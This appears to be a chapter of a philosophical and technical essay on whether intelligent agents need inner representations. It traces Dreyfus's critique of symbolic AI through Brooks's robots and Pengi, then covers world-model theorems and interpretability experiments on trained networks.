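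In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart cite the philosopher Edmund Husserl as a precedent. Husserl spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people understand about everyday objects. He kept finding that he had to include more, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". The brothers suspected that much of common sense isn't knowledge of facts. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how to respond to typical cases without any theory of how water behaves.

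This makes the third step plausible but doesn't prove it. A regress of recognition can end in something as simple as a thermostat, which detects a cold room without consulting a rule for recognising cold rooms. Dreyfus could agree that the regress ends, since he thinks it ends in skill. His disagreement with the symbolic researchers is about whether a programmer could put whatever ends the regress into a database. For a long time the researchers hardly argued the point. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Newell's admission that AI's replies to the objection had "simply not engaged this issue".

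The record up to the 1980s favoured the critics. Around 1970, researchers at MIT built programs for "microworlds", small artificial domains whose designers had decided in advance what could matter. One of these programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed typed commands about toy blocks. The researchers hoped to make such domains gradually more realistic and then join them up. That didn't work, and Winograd lost faith in the approach. He later taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

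### Brooks's layered robots

In March 1986 some graduate students got Dreyfus invited to the laboratory to explain why AI researchers should read Heidegger. The same year, Rodney Brooks of MIT published a paper arguing against robots that plan from inner models. He wrote that "the best model of the world is the world itself." Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but he had reached a similar view.

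Shakey's sensing, planning and acting all went through the model. Brooks instead built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors on its own. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things, the next make it wander, and a third send it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower layers could work without them.

Brooks said his robot handled the frame problem because it had no inner description to go out of date when something moved. A tea-making robot built on his principles would look for a spoon when it needed one, rather than keep a record of where the spoon was.

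That works as long as the spoon is somewhere the robot can see. If someone has put it in the dishwasher and shut the door, the robot has to search the whole kitchen or remember what happened, and remembering means keeping some record inside. David Kirsh made the case in 1991 that reactive robots of this kind have limits, and tasks like this one are where those limits should show up. (A later theorem about agents that can reach many different goals challenges Brooks's slogan more directly.)

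Dreyfus regarded the robots as an important advance but thought they avoided the frame problem instead of solving it. They responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do, so their designers had already decided what was relevant, and they didn't learn. He was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and Daniel Dennett planned as a next step, with speech and coordinated hands and eyes. By 2007, Cog was in a museum and, according to Dreyfus, had met none of its goals. Dennett told him that there had been progress on all of them and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the mistake was assuming that insect and human intelligence lie on one scale, which his brother compared to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

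### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, started explicitly from Heidegger. Their program Pengi played a video game, Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, after the linguists' term for pointing words such as "this" and "here". Such a representation picks out whatever is playing a certain role in the activity, such as the block that is next to the player and ready to kick. Different blocks can fill the role at different moments, and the program treats them all the same way. A program in Shakey's style would instead have given every block a name and coordinates.

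Representing objects by their roles makes a program much smaller. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 to the size of reactive plans, which settle in advance how to respond to each situation. If a plan had to distinguish 30 blocks of ice, each either dangerous or not, it would face 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A rule about "the block sliding towards me" covers all 30 blocks. Roles therefore partly answer Ginsberg's objection, but only where the same response suits every block. When the right move depends on how several particular blocks are arranged, the plan must again distinguish between combinations.

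Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that situated systems, as people called programs like Pengi, still use symbols. That is hard to deny for Pengi under Newell and Simon's definition of designation. Something inside the program lets it behave in ways that depend on a particular block, and the definition requires nothing more. But this requirement is so weak that the arms of Watt's governor come close to meeting it, since they let the engine behave in ways that depend on its speed. The full symbol system hypothesis also requires expressions that the system can build, store and modify freely, and Pengi doesn't obviously have those.

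By the earlier checklist, Pengi's role markers are weak stand-ins. They carry information about a block, and the program uses them to choose its moves. If a marker picked out the wrong block, the program would kick at the wrong moment. They are weak because "the block next to me" stands for nothing when there is no such block. Pengi plays a fast game without a detailed map, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligent action always needs one, but it still uses representations.

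Dreyfus admired Pengi more than he had expected to. He wrote that Agre had in one respect understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had at the time. Dreyfus had thought of equipment as a special class of objects, whereas Agre saw that someone absorbed in using a door experiences only a way out. Still, Dreyfus called the program a dead end because a fixed rule chose each kick, the program gained no skill by playing, and its designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in its world.

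### What Dreyfus wanted instead

Wheeler had hoped that his modest, action-oriented representations would do better. Dreyfus rejected this too. However modest the representations are, the system must still find the ones that are relevant now, so the frame problem returns.

Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied rabbits' sense of smell. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out a carrot, some connections grow stronger in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. The next time the rabbit meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Learning a new smell shifts all the other patterns a little. Freeman concluded that the patterns depend on what a smell has come to mean to the rabbit, not on the chemical. On Dreyfus's reading, the brain is tuned to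 respond to something the rabbit can eat, and no brain state represents the carrot or what to do with it.

This may not get rid of representation. The pattern occurs when there is food, prepares the rabbit to eat and could presumably occur by mistake, so it meets the conditions of information, use and error. If it tracks what the smell means to the rabbit, it still has content, though that content is closer to "food here" than to "carrot". Dreyfus adds in an endnote that Freeman's model must be supplemented with reinforcement learning. The rabbit must learn what reward to expect, and if the expected reward suddenly drops, its brain switches to another action, such as dragging the carrot away. A future reward isn't there to be smelled, so an inner state that tracks it looks like a stand-in for something absent.

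Freeman had programmed his model on a computer, and Dreyfus thought it might be the right approach. But he argued that what counts as significant for people depends on having a human body, human needs and a human upbringing. To act intelligently in the human world, a machine would therefore need a detailed model of a body very much like ours, with its pleasures and pains. He thought there was no chance that anyone would build such a model.

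### From cognition to coping

One reply is that most intelligent behaviour is skilled coping with what is present. Clark calls this the "Cognitive-to-Coping Shift". He grants that coping comes first, both in evolution and in a child's development, but points out that thinking about absent things could still be a large part of human intelligence. The teacher who opens a window without thinking about it also plans next week's lesson for pupils who aren't in the room.

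Clark accepts much of what Brooks and the others said against elaborate inner models. He describes vision research that exploits simple shortcuts. He can find his canary-yellow coffee cup by looking for something bright yellow, without analysing shapes. He can also reach for "wherever I'm looking", so pointing his eyes at an object replaces storing its coordinates. Yet the same researchers still wrote about inner databases that link, for instance, car keys to the kitchen table. They kept inner models but made them sparser and more tied to action.

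Dreyfus would say that only someone who already knows their way around classrooms can plan a lesson. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the planning itself happens without representations, and he doesn't claim that it does. He allows that people represent things when they step back from an activity to solve a problem, but he argues that this kind of thinking is secondary. So the representation claim may hold for some of what an agent does and fail for the rest. Dreyfus and Clark agree on this, although they would disagree about which parts it holds for.

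### Language models as a test

Language models challenge Dreyfus's argument in a way that Shakey and Pengi didn't. If someone tells a current model that a robot has carried a cup with a spoon in it from the cupboard to the table, and asks where the spoon is, it will normally answer that the spoon is on the table, in the cup. Nobody gave the model a frame axiom about spoons, and it has never held a spoon or had a use for one.

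A question like that is an easy test, because whoever asked it has already picked out the cup and the spoon. Dreyfus gives a harder example. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the jockey and the horse's age and past results. But occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People can see that such facts matter when they come across them. A coding agent does something comparable when it fixes the leap-year crash. The repository may contain thousands of files, the bug report mentions none of them, and the agent has to choose which to open. Agents sometimes choose the wrong files, but they choose well often enough for programmers to rely on them.

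The first step of the argument still holds, since picking the right file is itself a response to relevance. The third step also holds as Dreyfus stated it. Engineers produced this ability by training a network on an enormous amount of human writing, after decades of failing to produce it by writing down the background as facts. The fourth step is unaffected, because it concerns systems that work from stored facts, and a language model doesn't work that way. In this respect language models support Dreyfus's view. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had suggested that neural networks might vindicate Heidegger by behaving intelligently without a theory of the everyday world.

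The third step is harder to defend in a stronger version, which holds that the background is so much a matter of doing that no amount of text could convey it. Writers do leave most of the background out. Hardly anyone bothers to write that spoons go with cups, for example. But what they do write reflects enough of the background for a network to pick up a great deal of it.

Language models weaken the second step the most. Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked how a network could generalise as people do, given that any set of examples fits many different rules. A number sequence in an intelligence test always has more than one defensible continuation, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is reasonable. The brothers concluded that a network that learned such judgements from its own experience would need human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured.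 Language models have no such body, and there is little reason to think they have human needs, yet they generalise much as people do over a wide range of written tasks.

The brothers were writing about networks that learn from their own experience, but they allowed that a trainer could teach a network humanlike associations directly. Predicting human text is arguably teaching of that sort. They expected such a network to show only the intelligence its designer had built in for one context, and to lack the common sense to adapt to others. Language models, however, adapt to many contexts that no designer listed.

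A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models get their sense of relevance from text written by people with bodies. That is surely right about where the ability came from, but it makes human bodies only a causal influence on the model. To rule out machines without bodies, the second step needs having a body to be part of what it is to respond to relevance. Dreyfus predicted that a machine would need a model of a human body before it could act intelligently in the human world. That prediction looks wrong for the parts of that world that people conduct in writing.

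A model can explain how to hammer in a nail without being able to do it. Software is an unusually favourable domain because most of what matters in it is already text. Working in a kitchen would test the bodily half of the second step much better than working in a code repository does.

A correct answer about the spoon also doesn't show whether the network contains a model of the kitchen. Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss a small network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could identify.

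## Whether capable agents must contain a model of their world

Researchers can look inside a trained network for a model of its surroundings. Some have instead tried to prove that any system good enough at its task must have such a model, whatever its internal design. If such a proof held for agents in general, nobody could build a capable one on Rodney Brooks's principle that the world is its own best model.

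### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, whose title states their conclusion: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator holds something steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby judged regulators by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome, so the best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators respond to each state of the system in one fixed way, and they called such a regulator a model because its behaviour is a coarse copy of the system's.

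The proof establishes less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". If two responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator that chooses between them by coin toss does as well as any other, yet its response isn't a function of the system's state. The proof also counts a regulator as a model if its response is such a function, even one that gives the same response to every state. A heater jammed on would therefore count as a model of a room that happens to need constant heat, though nobody could learn anything about the room by studying the heater.

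Conant and Ashby concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model. But researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have since made many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

### Recovering an environment from an agent's choices

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, assume a much more capable agent, one that can pursue many different goals. They also require a more substantial model, one that someone could use to predict what each action will do.

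Their environment resembles Sutton and Barto's but has no reward. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other.

A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n such goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth n. Goals can also include alternatives, as in the example of a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

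The agent's policy has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds at a goal 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof is a method for working out P by asking the agent to choose. Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An experimenter doesn't know this figure and wants to learn it from the robot. She sets a goal with two alternatives:

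- beep, then push the door 20 times, with the door opening at most k times
- flash a light, then push the door 20 times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot's first move commits it to one of these options. A competent robot flashes when k is 5, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times, and beeps when k is 19. The experimenter raises k one step at a time and notes where the robot switches from flashing to beeping.

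A perfect robot switches at k = 14, because the chance that the door opens at most 13 times in 20 is 39%, and at most 14 times is 58%. The experimenter divides 14 by 20 to get 0.7. She doesn't have to wait for the robot to push the door, because she can see from its first move which alternative its policy favours.

With a less capable robot, she can't locate the switch as exactly. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 can choose the worse alternative whenever that is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. The switch can then come at 13, 14 or 15, so her estimate will be between 0.65 and 0.75.

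By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, she recovers the whole environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate P̂ stays within a bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals. A goal with twenty pushes has depth 41, since each push adds two steps, getting to the door and seeing the outcome, and the first move adds one more. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.11 at n = 51 and about 0.056 at n = 201, so four times as many pushes halve the bound. Even a poor agent's behavior reveals a lot if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound reaches the same 0.056 at a depth of 1,601.

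For a rare outcome with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.011, which is larger than the probability. So an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that such an outcome ever happens.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They let agents explore at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. Raising the maximum depth to 600 only reduced it to 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at depth 600, probably because deeper goals can't reveal what an agent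 never learned.

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so strictly the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked as long as they did well on average.

Each of these agents built an explicit model while exploring and planned with it. The method had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model when the agent has one. The experiment did not test whether the method would also recover a model from an agent trained without an explicit one, so that claim still rests on the proof.

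### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem needs goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing similar holds for a myopic agent, which pursues only the immediate outcome of its next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices put no limits at all on the transition probabilities. If a robot with one push to get through a wall always picks the left-hand door, that may be because the left door opens 90% of the time and the right one 80%. But the choice is equally good if both doors open 5% of the time, since then it doesn't matter which one the robot picks. Any set of one-step choices fits a world in which all actions have the same effects. (If the doors do differ, the robot still needs to get their order right, which is information of a rougher kind.)

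Brooks's robot Genghis, which follows people by their body heat, is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Nobody gives it goals, and its two rules depend on its current sensor readings. So Genghis isn't a counterexample, and the theorem gives no reason to think it has a hidden model.

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, but his argument and theirs partly concern different things. In the theorem, the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step, so it doesn't need to remember where objects are. But it can't see what an action would do before taking it. Brooks could keep his objection to inner maps of the current situation and still accept that an agent with long-term goals needs stored information about what its actions do.

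An agent can also find out what an action does by trying it. A coding agent in an unfamiliar repository runs the tests, reads the error messages and undoes changes that made things worse. The theorem is about agents that are already competent before they have tried anything. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to do some of its learning while acting if its environment is too complicated to learn in advance. They also assume that the agent can always get back to where it was, which excludes a good deal of real work, such as sending an email.

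### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

A robot that chooses at random may sometimes beep and sometimes flash for the same k, so the experimenter has to go by which response is more likely. If the failure rate is below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is larger at any given depth. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's bound at depth 201 is about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that never randomises. At a failure rate of one half the method stops working, because the robot could toss a fair coin every time. It would then achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but the experimenter would learn nothing about the door from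 its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal about 20 pushes, written out in full, lists every order in which the door might open or stick, which is over a million sequences. The simpler goals offer a choice between a run of openings and a run of failures. If a perfect agent chooses three openings in a row over a single failure, but a single failure over four openings in a row, its choices imply that the door opens with a probability between about 0.68 and 0.72.

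The result about hidden states is odder because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the best policy is to beep or flash, depending on the odds, and then move at random until the pushes have happened. The agent can achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals concern the actual states of the world. If they concerned observations, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, since moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

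Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result for partly hidden environments that can be restarted. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals in such an environment must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. This setting may be closer to that of a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests. To do well, the coding agent has to predict the test results, which isn't quite the same as predicting what the program will do to customers' bills.

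The knowledge an agent needs also depends on what it has to adapt to. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues show that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If a warning light and a siren in a factory always come on together, a robot there can pursue any goal without knowing which of them sets off the other. If somebody removes the light, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the siren will still sound.

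### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues return to Conant and Ashby's case of a regulator with a single task, but they define having a model differently. They want to make Dennett's intentional stance mathematically precise, so their theorem is about when an observer can treat a system as if it had beliefs. A belief here is the set of states that the environment might be in, as far as the agent can tell.

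For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. It has two inner states, on and off. The room warms by a degree a minute while the thermostat is on and cools by a degree a minute while it is off. The sensor detects only whether the room is at 19, at 22 or in between. The thermostat switches off at 22 and on at 19.

An observer can list the combinations of thermostat and room that recur: on with the room at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and off with the room at 20, 21 or 22. Once the thermostat and room are in one of these combinations, they never leave the list, and the temperature stays in the right range. Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator as a system for which at least one such list exists.

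The observer can now use the list to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. Its beliefs change in a way that is consistent with sensible reasoning. A person who knew only this, and that the heating was on, would expect 20, 21 or 22 a minute later. If the sensor then showed "in between", that person would conclude that the room was at 20 or 21. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is still 19, 20 or 21. This is vaguer than the person's conclusion but compatible with it, and the definition allows an agent to forget.

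The theorem is that a system is a good regulator of some environment exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs about that environment that update consistently and imply that its goal is being met. This holds even for needlessly complex regulators.

The drawback is that even very simple objects count as having models. A doorstop is a good regulator, so it has one. It has only one inner state, so its belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects and whose beliefs change with every clue. They place many agents from artificial life between the two, but they don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is.

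The observer also has to decide which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is, and which list of combinations to use. The beliefs the observer attributes to the system depend on these choices. If the thermostat could also regulate a fish tank, the observer could just as well treat it as having beliefs about the tank, even if nobody ever attached it to one. Virgo and colleagues don't think this makes the interpretations arbitrary, because the system's behaviour does contain the patterns that allow them. But they hold that a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

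The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives an observer much less freedom in choosing which model to attribute to an agent. Many models are compatible with success at a single goal, such as keeping a room warm. But if an agent does well at thousands of goals in one environment, its choices fit only a model whose probabilities are close to the real ones. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive beliefs from consistent choices, but those beliefs needn't be true. An observer may be able to use Savage's method to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random. With Richens and colleagues' theorem, the observer still has to define the states, actions and goals, but the agent's competence then largely determines which model fits.

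### A recoverable model and a model in use

Agents that meet Richens and colleagues' conditions must have a world model, if that means any information in a system from which one can predict how its environment will respond to actions. Zhu (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators, and Zhu notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. The representation claim is more specific, because it requires an inner state that stands for the sticky door and helps explain what the robot does about it.

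Suppose one robot stores the number 0.7 and uses it to work out each choice about the door, while a second looks up the same choices in a long table covering every goal and situation. An experimenter who questions them will recover 0.7 from both. But if someone changes the first robot's stored number to 0.3, all its choices about the door change together to suit a stickier door. Changing any single entry in the table would not have this effect. The stored number therefore meets the use condition for a representation. The second robot contains the same information but has no obvious vehicle that represents how sticky the door is.

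Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but they say it doesn't show that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. They also write that general agents "are" world models. That description fits the robot with the table fairly well, since anyone can calculate the probabilities from the table even though the robot never uses them.

One objection is that no real machine could hold such a table, since the number of possible goals, according to Cifuentes, grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that copes with all of them must have some compact way of producing its choices, and a reusable model is the natural candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on limits on storage and learning, which play no part in the theorem. The proof also uses only a few of those goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions there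 are 2,000 possible transitions, and 20 questions about each make 40,000. A phone could easily store a table with the right first move for each question, plus directions for getting from one state to another. The case that an agent actually uses a model therefore gets stronger as it handles more goals than the proof requires.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong, but in the main theorem the agent's competence guarantees that the recovered model is close to the truth. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent does well by the standards of its own model. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that one exists.

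A trained network computes its policy from its internal states, so any information an experimenter can recover from its choices must be somewhere in the network. That information could be in a few states that the network uses for many goals, or spread across thousands of separate learned responses. Researchers have to change the internal states and see how the choices change to tell which is the case.

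## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a trained network far more closely than a brain, because they can record every number it computes and overwrite any of them. They call these numbers activations. A language model handles text in fragments called tokens. Each token has a long list of activations that passes through a series of layers, and each layer changes the list a little. If the network represents anything, it does so through some pattern in these lists.

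### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot's network carries information about a door. She runs the robot thousands of times, records the activations and notes whether the door was open each time. She trains the probe on most of these runs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.

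An accurate probe shows that the information condition holds, provided the probe isn't computing the answer itself. The robot's camera image also contains the answer, and a powerful enough probe could extract it from there. Researchers therefore run the same probe on the raw input, or on an untrained network, and compare the results. Even then, the probe doesn't show whether the rest of the system uses the information in the activations.

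An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher leaves the input alone, overwrites the activations so that they register a shut door instead of an open one, and checks whether the robot takes another route. Almost any damage changes what a network does, so the behaviour has to change in the particular way she predicted, and more often than it does after a random change of the same size. The same experiment also provides evidence about error, because the robot's inner state is now false and its behaviour should be wrong in a corresponding way. To test the absence condition, she has to pick a task that involves something missing from the input.

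### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The colour on a square can therefore depend on much of the game so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move using only lists of moves, each naming one of 60 squares. The training data did not include the rules or any picture of the board.

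After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% or more they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with at least 25.4% on an untrained network.

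Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have included those positions.

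The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. They could also control the model's predictions by adding and subtracting vectors. So a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

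This network had no board to observe, so Rodney Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model couldn't apply to it. It keeps an inner record of the current position, a kind of record that Brooks's robots did without. The theorem by Richens and colleagues in the previous section concerned a different kind of information, about what actions do. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn several versions of the game's rules, observes that researchers who look inside networks have largely settled on the first sense of "world model", an inner state from which the current situation can be reconstructed.

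In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and historical figures. Linear probes could estimate from the models' activations where the places were and roughly when the people lived. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the real world, but an accurate probe alone can't show that a model uses that information to answer questions about geography.

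### A plan in an agent built without a planner

Richens and colleagues' experiment left out agents trained without an explicit model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies one such agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to look ahead. The agent's builders gave it no planning program or model of the game, and it learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

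Bush and colleagues guessed that, if the agent planned, it would do so square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it and in which direction, if any, it would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw picture of the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

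When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' arrows predicted its later moves more accurately with each round of computation. In some levels the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. In others they grew from a box and from a target at the same time.

To test whether the agent followed the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In levels that tested the agent's own path, this sent it the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Redirecting a box was harder, and worked in 56% of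 cases at the first layer, compared with 32% for random vectors, and 81% at the third, compared with 4%.

This is much stronger evidence that an agent uses an inner model than its choices alone could provide. The evidence is weakest on evaluation. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it assesses its plans by their predicted consequences, and their evidence for that is mainly a set of examples in which the arrows change for the better. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

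### Unspoken words in a language model

Language models write one token at a time, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". A pattern for the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line, which it ended with that word. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

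In July 2026 another Anthropic team went further. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that dispose a model to say a word at some point, whether or not it is about to say it. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from this average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would shift the second. E is the average over many tokens in a thousand varied prompts. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J_ℓ and then apply the step the model normally uses to turn its last layer into words. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

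The method also gives each word its own vector at each layer, so researchers can swap one word for another inside the network. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

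The test covered 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" vector might already contain a bit of "8", so that the swap replaced the answer directly.

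Swapping also changed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model would have written "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light" instead. The adjective changed along with the noun, so the planned word was already affecting the words before it.

The most useful finding for the representation claim is that a model can have an internal state that it doesn't use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The "Spanish" state scored just as highly in both tasks, so a probe would have found it in both, but only the first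 task depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues think the model continues the text using other internal states that carry the same information. They compare the states that these swaps control to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a limited store whose contents many brain processes can use, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

They also removed the ten strongest word vectors at each token, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests or classifying text as positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text.

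The lens can show words about a bug while a model is only reading code, which is the kind of inner state that the representation claim requires. But it gives only a loose collection of words. If a coding agent is looking for a leap-year bug, the lens might show "bug" and "date" without showing that the bug is in the date function. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and the word vectors account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

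Most of these experiments come from a company studying its own models, so outside checks matter. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the study in light of the neuroscientific theory, and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the method, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

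### Good predictions without the underlying law

Other experiments have found networks that predict well without an accurate model of what they are predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist. Some networks that gave good routes did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

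In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million adjustable values on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law or something equivalent, but its force predictions were poor.

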